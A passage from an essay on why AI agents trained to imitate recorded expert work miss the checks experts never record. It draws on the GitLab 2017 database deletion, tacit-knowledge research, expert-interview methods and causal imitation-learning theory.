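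Jeanette described allowing more than a minute as a precaution, but on the one occasion the researchers recount, she allowed exactly one. She was also discussing a different offline backup with Bob at the time, which probably contributed to the mix-up. If a developer had interviewed her and then added "waits several minutes" to her demonstrations, the description would have been wrong for that occasion.

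The most damaging example comes from outside the IBM studies. GitLab runs a website where programmers store and share code. In January 2017 it kept its database on a main server, db1, and a copy on a standby, db2. The standby had stopped keeping up, so engineers had to empty its data directory and copy the whole database again. According to GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017), an engineer emptied the directory on the correct server, but the copying program then hung and printed nothing useful. The engineers changed settings on the main server and tried again, without success.

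At about half past eleven at night, one of the engineers wondered whether the failed attempts had left files in the standby's directory and decided to empty it again, but ran the deletion on the main server instead. The deletion stopped a second or two after the engineer noticed, by which time most of the database was gone. According to GitLab's first public account, which InfoQ (2017) quotes, about 4.5 GB of 300 GB remained.

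A glance at the prompt is meant to prevent almost exactly this accident. Neither account records whether the engineer looked. The engineer may not have read the server's name, or may have read it and seen what they expected, since the two full names, `db1.cluster.gitlab.com` and `db2.cluster.gitlab.com`, differ by one digit. GitLab planned to change the prompts on all its servers to make them easier to tell apart. It decided against relying on a safer version of `rm` because this would protect against one kind of accident but not the many other ways of losing data.

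The backups failed as well. GitLab was supposed to make one every 24 hours, but the storage for them was empty. The backup program was the wrong version for the database and had been stopping with an error. It sent warnings by email, but the receiving mail server rejected them. GitLab used another kind of backup for some servers but not for the database, because everyone assumed that the other methods were enough. Most of the data survived only because an engineer happened to have taken a snapshot about six hours earlier, for an unrelated test. GitLab still lost the changes made since then, affecting roughly 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new accounts, and the site was down for about 18 hours.

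When the administrator deleted her old database directory, her hidden context was a colleague's word that the backup had finished. At GitLab, a colleague could have honestly said that backups ran every night and been wrong. Barrett and colleagues relay an older case in which an operator reformatted a backup disk, believing there was a second backup. The second backup had failed long before, and the main database crashed during the reformatting. Recording what experts believed when they acted would capture some false beliefs, and an agent that queried the backup system directly might do better than the person it learned from.

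The engineers working that evening also didn't know that the copying program often waits silently for the main server to start sending data. The silence that worried them was normal, so the second deletion would have been unnecessary even on the right server. One GitLab engineer knew about the wait but wasn't there, and neither the program's manual nor GitLab's own instructions made it clear.

GitLab didn't publish the exact commands, but the correct deletion and the disastrous one probably looked much alike. Ordinary shell histories omit the server's name, so a model might have no way to tell which of the two to imitate. Published incidents also can't show how common such lapses are, because companies report deletions that go wrong but not the times an engineer reads the prompt, notices the wrong server and switches windows.

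This matters for training because a missing check has at least three possible explanations: the expert may have checked in a way the recording didn't capture, had good reason not to check, or been careless and lucky. The field studies contain clear examples of the first and the last, but they offer no way to tell from the command alone which explanation is right.

### Programmers and control-room operators

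Researchers in other fields have tried to observe checking that ordinary records omit. *Reading Between the Lines* (Mozannar et al., 2022) studied 21 programmers using an early version of GitHub Copilot, which suggested code as they typed. The tool logged when it showed a suggestion and when the programmer accepted or rejected it. Afterwards the programmers watched recordings of their own sessions and labelled what they had been doing in each stretch. They labelled about a fifth of their time as thinking about or verifying suggestions, more than any other activity. They sometimes accepted a suggestion and put off examining it, so an acceptance in the log didn't mean that anyone had checked the code.

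That way of working is already dated, since agents now write whole programs. The labels also depend on the programmers' memory of what they were thinking. But the study roughly measured an activity that appeared in the log only as gaps, which the IBM team did not try to do for administrators.

Researchers have been observing operators in nuclear power stations for longer. Operators there spend much of a normal shift watching instruments. Roth, in *'FINISHING THE INTERFACE DESIGN'*, summarises a field study she carried out with Mumaw, Vicente and Burns at two Canadian plants, which found that this work was closer to problem-solving. Designers had commonly assumed that operators just had to stay alert until something changed. *Operator monitoring during normal operations* (1997) appears to describe the same research, and reports that the researchers observed and interviewed 27 operators for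 more than 200 hours.

The operators had developed techniques, not found in any manual, for removing meaningless changes from the displays, making important information stand out, and getting information that the equipment was not designed to provide. *There is more to monitoring a nuclear power plant* reports strong similarities between an older, almost entirely analogue control room and a newer, somewhat more computerised one, both in what made monitoring difficult and in how operators dealt with it. That makes it less likely that the techniques were specific to one control room. A plant's own log of alarms and control settings would presumably contain little of this, because looking at a dial does not change anything the log records.

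Control-room operators can do a lot of skilled checking without leaving a record, but that is not evidence that system administrators do as much. Barrett and colleagues at IBM rarely saw administrators look through a console's displays to see how things were. Mostly, the administrators reacted to failures. One told the researchers that a system had been effectively out of action for two days before anybody realised, after which he bought a monitoring tool with his own money.

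Woods and Hollnagel recount that in the year after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, a team watched operators deal with simulated faults in a full-scale copy of a control room. Over several of these exercises, one operator would walk over to check the reactor displays, and the observers couldn't work out what had prompted him to do it. When they asked the operators, they got only vague, general answers.

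## Can experts say what the recordings leave out?

The Three Mile Island operators may have given vague answers because they no longer noticed whatever had sent their colleague to the reactor displays. Or they may have known what it was but not realised which detail an outsider needed. A better question would help an expert who knew the detail, but one who had never noticed the cue might have no answer or give a sincere but wrong one. It matters how often each of these cases occurs, because anyone who wants to add the missing checks to a set of recordings will probably start by asking the experts.

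### Knowing without being able to tell

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, gave the problem its best-known wording in *The Tacit Dimension*, which starts from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". His earlier paper *Tacit Knowing* (1962) gives the reasoning by separating two kinds of awareness. We can attend to something, or we can rely on it while attending to something else. A cyclist attends to the road and relies on many small muscular adjustments. She must in some sense know how to make them, because she stays upright, but she can't say what they are, and her own theory of how she balances may be completely wrong.

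Polanyi thought that nobody can use something and focus on it at the same time. A batsman who looks at his bat instead of the ball misses the stroke. If the same is true of administrators, asking one to pay attention to how she checks things while she works could make her checks worse. Researchers have since tested whether talking while working does this kind of harm.

Polanyi thought the parts of a skill could sometimes be identified. Motion studies can find some of a cyclist's adjustments, though he doubted they could ever find them all. He also describes an experiment in which the psychologists Lazarus and McCleary briefly showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. People began to anticipate the shock when those syllables appeared, but when asked which syllables they were, they named the wrong ones. An interviewer who relied on their answers would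 have recorded a rule that didn't match their behaviour.

Even a correct description may leave a gap. A pupil has to work out how to carry out an instruction, and Polanyi argued that whatever the pupil discovers this way is something the teacher has not managed to tell. The notes that Christine and Mike used at IBM had such a gap in the instruction to check that the tables "were created properly".

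In *Knowing How and Knowing That*, the philosopher Gilbert Ryle (1945) attacked the idea that people act intelligently only when they first consider a suitable rule and then follow it. A person can consider rules well or badly, since she might pick an irrelevant rule or think of the right one too late. If doing it well required her to consider a further rule first, she would need another rule for that one, and could never begin. So people must do at least some intelligent things without consulting a rule. Ryle imagines a clever chess player who tells a stupid opponent every maxim he can think of. The opponent learns them all by heart and still plays badly, because he can't see which maxim fits the position.

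Ryle (1949) writes in *The Concept of Mind* that to act intelligently is "to do one thing in a certain manner", without a second, hidden act. He adds that a camera can't record a skill separately because a skill is a disposition to act in certain ways when the situation calls for it, rather than an event. A boy who understands chess and a boy who moves a knight at random may make the same legal move. The difference shows in other moves, such as illegal ones, which the boy who understands chess avoids and protests against.

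This complicates the idea that a recording of the administrator at the standby server is simply missing some items. Her glance at the prompt and her colleague's remark were events, and a good enough recorder could in principle have captured something of both. But her readiness to stop had no occasion to show itself that afternoon, because nothing was wrong. A thousand more recordings of uneventful deletions would therefore add very little. Recordings in which the prompt showed the wrong name, or the backup had failed, would add much more.

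Ryle was more hopeful than Polanyi about putting reasons into words. He thought it was always possible in principle to state why a skilled person tends to succeed, but that someone could know the statement without having the skill. Philosophers still disagree about whether knowing how is a kind of factual knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle* contends that some recent critics have framed the question in terms Ryle would have rejected. The chess example holds up fairly well whichever side is right. An administrator could write out all her maxims for safe deletion, but somebody would still have to judge when each one applied.

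### Why nobody could build a laser from the instructions

Some of the best evidence on how much instructions leave out comes from physics. In early 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure, something other groups had been trying to achieve. The sociologist Harry Collins interviewed staff at seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and later people at the five North American laboratories that had helped them (*The TEA Set*, 1974).

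Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. The successful groups had visited or telephoned a laboratory that already had one, or had hired someone who had worked there. Even then, the first attempt after a visit often failed.

In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins explains one of the missing details. Someone working from a circuit diagram would naturally put a big, heavy capacitor on the bench. This made the wire to the top electrode too long, and its inductance (its opposition to a changing current) stopped the laser from working. People who had seen a working laser built a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode. The instruction "keep this wire short" would have been easy to write down, but at first nobody knew it was necessary.

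The experts could also overstate what was necessary. One laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. A group that tried to follow this advice could not do it. Another British group filed the electrodes roughly to shape from templates, and an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked well. An expert administrator's account of her precautions may likewise include some that do nothing.

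Some scientists withheld information deliberately because their laboratories were competing. One told Collins that he always told the truth, "but not the whole truth". Administrators may have similar motives. An administrator who shares the Meta employees' fear of being replaced has good reason to answer only the questions she is asked.

In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, Collins later sorted tacit knowledge into three kinds. Relational tacit knowledge could be stated, but people keep it secret or don't realise that someone else needs it. Somatic tacit knowledge is held in the body, like the ability to balance on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community. The publisher's description of the book in which Collins set out this scheme gives two examples of collective tacit knowledge, the rules of a language and the knowledge that lets a cyclist get through traffic.

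Collins believes that people could in principle spell out relational and somatic knowledge, but that nobody can spell out collective knowledge "as far as we can foresee", because there is no scientific account of social life. Much of what the laser builders lacked was relational knowledge. Collins warns that the three kinds usually occur together and feel alike to learners, who have to pick up each kind by spending time with someone who has it.

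A second physics case shows how hard even the shallow kind of tacit knowledge can be to pass on. A team at Moscow State University had reported for about 20 years that sapphire crystals, once set vibrating, rang for an extraordinarily long time, but no Western laboratory could match the measurements. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) follows a Glasgow group that finally matched them in the summer of 1999, after a week in Moscow and two visits from a Russian experimenter.

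The Russian hung the crystal from a much shorter thread than the Glasgow group had been using, and he greased the thread by running it across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. The Glasgow group adopted the ear method but found that only some of them had the right sort of skin. But the group's leader thought the main thing they learned was patience. They had been inclined to accept a figure when several runs in a morning agreed, whereas the Russian would carry on for days, changing the set-up by tiny amounts, before he believed a result. Collins points out that scientists can write in a published report that the clamp holding the thread is important, but they have no exact vocabulary for how much care to take over it.

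He suggests that scientists publish how many attempts a result took them and how many it still takes. A similar record would have helped GitLab's engineers, who didn't know how long their copying program normally ran without showing any output.

### Sorting the administrator's checks

Collins's scheme gives a rough idea of how much of the administrator's caution she could write down.

| What she relied on | Nearest kind | Could she write it down? |
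|---|---|---|
| The backup had finished | Relational | Yes, in a sentence |
| Nobody uses the directory | Relational | Yes, though she may have forgotten how she learned it |
| The prompt had the standby's name in it | Relational for the rule, somatic for spotting a wrong name at a glance | The rule, yes |
| She had no window open on the main server | Relational | Yes, if she realises that the habit protects her |
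| Her colleague's word was good enough | Collective | Only in part |

The somatic entry fits its category only loosely, since reading a prompt isn't much like balancing on a bicycle. It is also the entry an agent can most easily do without, because a program can compare two names character by character and doesn't need the administrator's trained eye.

The last row is harder because whether a colleague's word is enough depends on which colleague, how bad the loss would be, and what the team would consider reckless. Her employer could replace the judgement with a rule, such as querying the backup system before every deletion. But the rule wouldn't cover a night when the disk was nearly full and the backup system wasn't responding, and people would then have to judge what was reasonable. In Collins's example, a machine can do much of a master baker's work but can't judge how far a loaf may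 fall short and still be acceptable.

Collins was not writing about language models, and this argument is hard to apply to them. The rules of a language are a standard example of collective knowledge. Nobody has written all of them down, yet language models produce fluent, grammatical text. So a model may be able to learn knowledge that no one can state, if the effects of that knowledge appear often enough in the training data. The rules of English affect billions of sentences, while one team's sense of when to trust a colleague's word without checking has left far fewer traces, most of them spoken.

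Going by the table, then, the administrator could put most of her caution into words. Her trouble would be in thinking of it.

### What practice does to attention

Psychologists use the term automaticity when a practised step no longer needs conscious attention. Koh, Koedinger and colleagues (2015), in *Expertise in Cognitive Task Analysis Interviews*, give this as the reason experts may be unable to describe their procedures completely or accurately. Ryle gives the example of a boy learning chess, who first recites the rules and then goes over them in his head as he plays. Soon he follows them without thinking, and eventually he may no longer be able to state them. To teach a beginner, he would then have to make the correct moves himself and take back the beginner's wrong ones.

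A newly hired administrator presumably reads the server's name on purpose. After several thousand prompts, she may do it without noticing. If so, an interview would tend to miss the checks she makes most often. It would be better at recovering information like the colleague's remark, which was new to her that afternoon and which she had to think about.

Automatic checks can also stop working without the person noticing. Ryle contrasts someone walking along a pavement, who doesn't need to mind his steps, with a mountaineer crossing icy rocks in the dark, who tests each foothold and is ready for an emergency. Both may move fluently. An administrator might truthfully say that she always looks at the prompt, even though looking has become as automatic as walking on a pavement and she would no longer notice a wrong digit.

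The psychologist Gary Klein ran into a related problem when he began to study firefighters. According to ShadowBox Training's *A Primer on Recognition Primed Decision-Making (RPD)* (2025), the first fire chief he interviewed said, "I don't make decisions," and explained that he just followed protocol.

Klein's answer was that experts under pressure seldom compare options. In his model of recognition-primed decision making (Klein, 1993, in *Decision Making in Action*), a commander recognises a situation as typical, and a typical response comes to mind. He imagines carrying it out. If he foresees no trouble, he acts; otherwise, he adjusts the plan or thinks of another. Someone who works like this could honestly deny making decisions, because he considers only one plan at a time.

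The model fits the deletion quite well. A full disk on a standby is a familiar problem, and removing an old directory is the usual fix. She checks this fix by imagining the directory gone and asking herself what would break. She runs no command to do this, and may not think of it as a check at all. The model also suggests how written explanations could go wrong. A rationale in which she weighs three ways of freeing disk space and picks the best would read like careful thought, but might describe a comparison she never made.

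### How much do experts leave out?

People who write about expertise often give a figure for how much experts leave out when they describe how to perform a complex task. Yates, Feldon and Clark (2011), in *Using cognitive task analysis to capture expert knowledge and skills*, say that experts omit "about 70%" of the decisions they make. The text describes a training workshop at an education conference and cites no study for the figure.

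A surgical study, *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014), arrived at nearly the same number. Researchers at the University of Southern California filmed three experts teaching a cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation in which a surgeon cuts through the front of the neck to open an airway. They then interviewed the same experts using cognitive task analysis, a family of structured methods for drawing out the decisions behind skilled work. They interviewed three more surgeons in the same way and compiled a reference list of 46 steps, made up of 27 actions, 14 pieces of clinical knowledge and 5 decisions.

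While teaching, the experts left out an average of 51% of the actions, 71% of the knowledge and 73% of the decisions, or about 60% of the whole list. They explained how to perform an action, rather than just naming it, only 13% of the time.

The figure for decisions is based on only 15 chances to mention one, from three experts and five decisions, and the experts missed about 11 of them. If one surgeon had mentioned one more decision, the figure would have dropped by nearly seven percentage points. The study is decent evidence that experts leave out a great deal when they teach, but it can't establish 70% as a general figure for experts. Its close match with the earlier claim may be partly luck.

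The interviews better show how much questions can recover. Speaking freely, the experts described an average of 20 of the 46 steps (44%). With prompting, they described 31 (66%), so the questions recovered 11 of the 26 missing steps but not the other 15.

At least one surgeon had described each of those 15 steps, since that was the only way a step could get onto the list. Interviewing several people will therefore probably recover more than pressing one person harder. The 66% figure probably overestimates how much an expert can tell, because the list excludes anything that none of the surgeons could put into words. It could also be an underestimate in another respect, since a surgeon might omit a step simply because she does the operation differently.

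This is indirect evidence about system administration, because surgeons work with their hands and these surgeons were speaking to learners from memory. An administrator could look at her shell history while she talked, which might help her remember. But the history already contains her actions, which the surgeons described best. An interviewer would need her mainly for the knowledge and the decisions, and the surgeons left out more than 70% of those. The study doesn't show which of these differences would matter more.

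### Interviews about a particular case

Trainers encountered the limits of recorded behaviour long before anyone wanted to train agents. Militello, Hutton and colleagues (1997) explain in *Applied Cognitive Task Analysis (ACTA) Methodology* that the US Navy's course designers used methods that catalogued what people did. Those methods worked well for procedures but helped little with judgement. A shell history has much the same strengths and weaknesses.

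One of the most widely used alternatives is the critical decision method, which asks about one real incident instead of how the expert works in general. Klein and MacGregor (1988), in *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making*, describe it as an extension of an older method called the critical incident technique. According to Klein, Calderwood and MacGregor, researchers have used it with fire commanders, paramedics, tank platoon leaders and computer programmers, among others. Koh and colleagues summarise its four phases:

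1. The interviewer and the expert choose a difficult incident in which the expert's skill affected the outcome.
2. The expert tells the story in more detail, and they build a timeline.
3. The interviewer goes through the important decisions, asking what the expert noticed and what else she could have done.
4. The interviewer asks what she would have done if the circumstances had been different.

*Protocols for Cognitive Task Analysis* (Hoffman, 2005) includes a shortened version with ready-made questions, several of which suit the database deletion. The interviewer asks what information the expert used for a judgement and then where she got it, which should lead her to mention the colleague. The interviewer also asks how she knew whether she could trust the guidance she was following, and she might then admit that she had taken the colleague's word for it.

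The what-if questions can draw out decisions that a recorder can't capture. If the administrator is asked what she would have done if the backup had failed, she might say that she would have waited, which leaves no line in a shell history. Her answer would also describe part of the disposition that Ryle thought a camera couldn't catch. But it is only a prediction about herself, and Jeanette's account of the delay she usually allowed before a backup didn't match what she did on the day of her near miss.

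Militello and colleagues designed a simpler set of methods for people without a background in psychology. In one of these, the Knowledge Audit, the interviewer goes through types of skill that research has linked to expertise and asks for an example of each. The version in Hoffman's collection includes a question about a time when the expert's own judgement differed from what the equipment indicated. In the original method, the interviewer also asks what mistakes a less experienced person might have made in the same situation. That question seems promising for studying deletions, because a novice's likely mistake is often the one the expert's check is meant to prevent.

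Interviews can reveal rules that are easy to state but that no manual would include. Hoffman tells of a weather forecaster who predicted when fog would lift by looking towards the city centre and counting the floors she could see on the buildings. If the tenth floor was still hidden at ten in the morning, pilots would not take off until after lunch.

Good interviewing takes skill too, and interviewers can't fully explain how they do it. Koh and colleagues therefore applied the method to its own practitioners. They analysed eight interviews that one experienced interviewer had held with six biologists, in which he spoke 473 times. Most often, 171 times, he repeated what the expert had just said so that the expert could correct it. He asked 68 times for the criteria behind a choice, but only 19 times for a list of the options. He tended to ask further questions when an expert used verbs such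 as "determine" and "decide", because they often hid a decision that the expert had skipped over.

Giving a large dataset that much attention would be hard. Nayak and colleagues' computer-use dataset has about 10,000 tasks, and even a half-hour interview about each would take 5,000 hours.

There is evidence that training based on cognitive task analysis helps human learners. Tofel-Grehl and Feldon's 2013 meta-analysis found a large average benefit over other training. Militello, one of the field's leading developers, reports in *The Design, Development, and Application of Cognitive Task Analysis Methods* (2026) that a course built from cognitive task analysis interviews improved patient outcomes and doctors' recognition of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

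Better training doesn't show that the experts' accounts were complete, or even true. A partial account could improve a course that used to leave out most of the decisions, and careful redesign may have improved the course in other ways. The learners were also people, who could ask questions and fill gaps with common sense, while an agent trained on a fixed set of written explanations can't ask the expert what she meant.

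### Can people report their own reasons?

In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson raised the possibility that people sincerely give reasons that had nothing to do with what they did, which would be a worse problem than experts leaving things out. In their most famous demonstration, passers-by judged the quality of four pairs of nylon stockings in a row. The pairs were identical, but people strongly favoured the one on the far right. When asked why, they talked about things like the knit, and nobody mentioned its position.

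Nisbett and Wilson argued that people explaining their own behaviour often pick a cause that sounds plausible, as an outsider would. If that is right, an administrator asked why her deletion was safe might answer "I checked the prompt" because careful administrators check prompts, and she could believe it whether or not she had looked. The IBM team's finding that administrators' accounts of their activities didn't always match the video is consistent with this, though it concerns what they did rather than why.

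Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know many private facts about themselves, including what they have been paying attention to. "My colleague told me the backup had finished" is a report of that kind, and the colleague could confirm it. Their criticism applies more to the administrator's claim that she would not have deleted the directory without hearing this.

K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon replied that the reliability of verbal reports depends on how and when researchers ask for them. They thought reports trustworthy when people say what they are thinking as they work, or immediately afterwards while they still remember it. In the think-aloud method, researchers ask people only to voice their thoughts. If researchers ask for reasons too, people may give ones that were not part of their original thinking, and the report becomes less reliable.

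On this view, participants in the stockings experiment were asked a question they could not have answered from memory, since none of them had been thinking about position. The two camps therefore disagree less than they seem to. Both would expect the administrator to report accurately on what she was attending to, but poorly on influences she never noticed. After years of practice, a glance at the prompt may have become one of those unnoticed influences.

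Critics of think-aloud have also worried that speaking changes the work. Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, note that some studies support this, but that a later meta-analysis of 94 studies by Fox, Ericsson and Best found no evidence of it. Ericsson was not a neutral judge, because he had helped write the theory being tested. The same meta-analysis found that asking people to describe or explain their actions did change their performance, usually for the better.

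That last result suggests that an administrator who has to justify each command as she types it may well work more carefully, which could make her a better example to copy. But the recording would no longer show how she normally works, and she might have come up with the reasons only because she had to give them.

Wurgaft and colleagues ran what they believe is the largest think-aloud experiment so far. They asked 640 people to think aloud while playing the Game of 24, in which players combine four numbers by arithmetic to make 24, and another 60 to play without that instruction. On the same problems, the think-aloud group solved 49% and the other group 53%, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.067). The think-aloud group also took longer, about 125 seconds a problem against 118, and this difference was more reliable (p = 0.008). The same problems were hard for both groups, so speaking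 probably didn't change how people solved them.

Arithmetic puzzles suit the method because people tend to work through them in words and numbers anyway. But much of the administrator's checking is quick and visual, and she may have nothing in mind that she could say aloud. Even with the puzzles, 1,240 of the 6,400 recordings contained nothing relevant to the game, although the software told players to speak up whenever they had been too quiet over a 20-second stretch.

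## What does an agent learn when the reason for an action is missing from the data?

Suppose a developer skips the interviews and trains a model only on the administrator's recordings. The recordings contain the commands she typed and the text on her screen, but not her colleague's remark about the backup. We start with the simple case, in which the model fits these recordings well and has learned from nothing else. We can then predict with a short calculation what it will do when it gets the same request. Real language models have also learned from a great deal of other data, which may change the answer.

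### The clone learns an average

Let o stand for the recorded text in front of the expert and u for the hidden context, which here is whether the backup finished. Her choice depends on both, so π_E(a | o, u) is the probability that she takes action a when she knows both. The model gets only o. Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, prove that the best possible clone, meaning a model that behaviour cloning has fitted perfectly, follows this rule:

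π(a | o) = Σᵤ P(u | o) · π_E(a | o, u)

The clone's behaviour is an average of what the expert would do in each hidden context, weighted by how often that context occurs with the recorded text. Weihs and colleagues call this policy averaging.

Some invented numbers show how training arrives at the average. Imagine that the administrator gets the same request 1,000 times, with the same text on the screen each time. In 980 cases the backup has finished and she deletes the directory. In the other 20 it has failed, and she always stops. If the model gives deletion a probability of q, its average training penalty per session is

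− 0.98 log q − 0.02 log(1 − q)

The penalty is 0.149 at q = 0.9 and 0.139 at q = 0.999. It reaches its lowest value, 0.098, at q = 0.98, which is how often she deleted.

The clone can therefore learn only how often she stops, not when, so it deletes in 98% of runs whether or not the backup has finished. Over 1,000 runs, it makes 20 × 0.98 = 19.6 wrong deletions on average, while she makes none. It also declines to delete about 20 times, nearly always when deleting would have been safe.

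More recordings of the same kind don't help. With 100 sessions, the model might estimate the probability of deletion at 97% or 99%, and with a million its estimate would be very close to 98%. A larger model would reach the same estimate.

The figure of 19.6 is correct only if the data include the sessions in which she stopped. A shell history doesn't record them, and a developer who keeps only completed tasks would discard them as failures. Every remaining session ends in a deletion, so the clone always deletes and makes 20 mistakes instead of 19.6. The clone also always deletes if the developer keeps all the sessions but sets the model to take its most probable action every time.

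The clone does much worse on servers where backups fail more often than they did on hers. If the deletion is unsafe in 10% of its runs, the clone makes 98 wrong deletions per 1,000 runs, because nothing in its input indicates that the odds have changed.

Recorded checks help roughly in proportion to how common they are. Suppose the experts query the backup system before deciding in 15% of sessions, and do so equally often whether the backup has worked or failed. If the clone copies this habit and acts on the answer, it makes mistakes only in the other 85% of runs.

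| Who decides | Wrong deletions per 1,000 runs, 2% unsafe | Wrong deletions per 1,000 runs, 10% unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| The expert | 0 | 0 |
| Clone trained on all her sessions | 19.6 | 98 |
| Clone trained on completed deletions only | 20 | 100 |
| Clone trained on experts who type a check in 15% of sessions | 16.7 | 83 |

The zeros for the expert are generous. GitLab's engineers also believed they had backups, and a real administrator would sometimes be wrong about hers.

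### An expert who knows the answer doesn't look for it

A careful expert queries the backup system in only 15% of sessions, presumably because somebody has already told her the backup status in the other 85%. Her actual rule might be strict. She always finds out the status, and types a query only when nobody has told her.

The averaging formula applies to the query as well as the deletion. The clone can't tell whether she had heard from her colleague in a given session, so it learns to query 15% of the time. But no colleague ever tells the clone anything, so by her rule it should query every time.

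Weihs and colleagues use the term imitation gap for the difference between the teacher's behaviour and what the student learns from it. In one of their examples, an agent faces several doors, say four. The first door gives 1 point but needs a long code, which the agent would have to find by trial and error. Of the other three, one gives 2 points and two take away 2, and the good one changes each time. An agent that doesn't know which of the three is good should learn the code. An expert who has been told opens the good door. A clone of that expert doesn't know which door is good, so it picks one of the three at random and loses two-thirds of a point on average. It also has no example of entering the code, because the expert never needed to.

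In another of their examples, an agent starts in the middle of a corridor with its goal at one end, and can see only a few steps ahead. The sensible plan is to walk to one end and turn round if the goal isn't there. The expert knows where the goal is and walks straight to it, going left in half the recordings and right in the other half. The clone goes left or right at random at each step until it comes within sight of an end.

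*A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) says that the exploratory behaviour "is never demonstrated". An agent that learns by imitation needs to see someone look for an answer they don't know, and skilled people in familiar surroundings rarely do that.

These are toy problems, but there is some experimental evidence that missing information causes the failures. *RAIL* (2026) reports that four imitation methods, including behaviour cloning, failed in four simulated environments where the student saw less than its teacher. When the experimenters gave the students the teachers' information without changing the training procedure, all four methods matched or approached the teachers' performance.

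Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues (2025), in *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better*, changed what the expert knew instead. People played two maze games, some seeing the whole maze and others only their immediate surroundings. All the recordings showed the whole maze, so the clones got the same kind of input. Clones of the players with the restricted view did better in mazes they had not been trained on, apparently because those players had to explore. The team found the same pattern when people steered a robot to fit pegs into holes without seeing the hole's shape. The comparison with the administrator is imperfect, because these clones saw more than their experts, whereas her clone sees less than she does. But the experiments show that clones trained on recordings in the same format can learn different things depending on what the demonstrator knew.

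Something similar happens when language models write out their reasoning. In *self-distillation*, a developer trains a model on answers that the same model wrote with extra help. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) had a small reasoning model answer 100 maths problems, once unaided and once with a full solution in front of it. They counted ten words that often signal doubt or checking, such as "wait", "maybe" and "check". The unaided answers averaged 182.5 of these words and the guided ones 8.8.

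They then trained one copy of the model on 800 correct unaided answers and another on 800 correct guided ones. On AIME 2024, a hard school mathematics competition, the original model scored 54.8, the copy trained on unaided answers scored 51.0, and the one trained on guided answers scored 20.2. Both sets contained only correct answers, but the guided ones were written with the solutions available, so there was no need to search for them. The model had to take the test without the solutions.

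The guided answers were also about a sixth as long, so this comparison doesn't show how much of the fall came from losing the doubts and how much from losing the working around them. The harm doesn't always appear, either. Kim and colleagues note that in chemistry, training with a better-informed teacher had improved scores while shortening the answers, and they suggest that it works when the range of tasks is narrow. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of such methods, describes the informed teacher as passing on a mixture of real understanding and a shortcut that depends on having the answer, and finds that the shortcut distorts only a small fraction of the words. The same is probably true of a recorded deletion, where nearly everything the administrator typed is worth copying and the trouble is concentrated at the point where she didn't need to look.

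### When is imitation still safe?

Many missing facts are harmless. If the administrator deletes the directory on Tuesday because she has a dentist's appointment on Wednesday, the recording lacks her reason, but the appointment doesn't affect whether anyone loses data. A clone that learns only how often she picks each day does as well as she does.

Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2020), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, turn this distinction into an exact test for a single decision. The test starts from a causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects. The person applying it deletes the arrows that leave the action, which leaves only the links between action and outcome that don't run through the action's effects. She then looks for a set of facts that the learner can see and that makes the action and the outcome statistically independent. If there is such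 a set, a clone that uses only those facts will match the expert's results. If there isn't, the diagram and the recordings together can't guarantee a match, however many recordings there are.

The database deletion fails this test. The state of the backup influences the administrator's decision through her colleague, and it also determines whether a deletion would lose data permanently. This creates a path from the action back to the backup and on to the outcome, and nothing in the recording blocks it. If she had ignored her colleague and decided only from a backup log on her screen, the log would have blocked the path and the deletion would have passed. The dentist's appointment passes because no arrow runs from it to the outcome.

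Zhang and colleagues illustrate the failure with drone footage of traffic. A driver reacts to the tail lights of the car in front, which the footage doesn't show. In their simplified version, the driver always makes the right choice, but a clone that perfectly reproduces the recorded behaviour makes it half the time, no better than chance.

They also show that the particular numbers in the data sometimes make imitation possible even when the diagram fails the test. The larger practical obstacle is that someone has to draw the diagram, including the hidden facts. An employer that could list every unrecorded fact behind its administrators' deletions would already have done most of the work of recording those facts.

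Real sessions contain many decisions, and *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2021) extends the test to sequences. Its opening example is a self-driving car that has cameras but no microphone, learning from drivers who can hear horns. If the horns depend only on where the surrounding cars are, and the cameras cover the front, back and sides, the car can work out when a horn would have sounded and match the driver. Without the side cameras, it does no better than chance. So a hidden cue does no harm if the recording contains whatever produced it. The colleague's remark would be harmless in this way if he had read it off a status page and the recorder had captured the page.

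When a task takes several actions, an expert's early action may reflect something she knew, and the outcome may depend on how the early and late actions fit together. Kumor and colleagues construct a case that passes an older test for sequences, yet an imitator can do no better than chance because its first action can't reflect what the expert knew. They also find cases in which a later action makes an earlier mistake irrelevant. Similarly, an administrator who renames a directory and waits a week before deleting it leaves herself time to undo a mistake.

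*Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) describes the full calculation for the sequential test as infeasible for long tasks and replaces it with one that considers only a short window of recent steps. In the paper's simulated mazes, a robot learns from an expert who can sense which way she is facing. The robot has only a compass, which a hidden wind disturbs. Ordinary imitation methods learn to follow the compass because its readings correlated with the expert's turns in training, and they almost never reach the goal once the wind changes. The new methods ignore the compass and average about 90% of the expert's success rate.

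A shell history could easily contain a cue that merely correlates with the missing reason. If the colleague usually confirmed the backup at lunch, the administrator's deletions would cluster in the early afternoon, and a model that saw the timestamps could learn that early afternoon is a good time to delete things. That rule would work until somebody moved the backup to another hour. The short window is harder to apply to system administration because it assumes that influences fade within a limited number of steps, whereas the administrator learned weeks before the deletion that nobody uses the directory.

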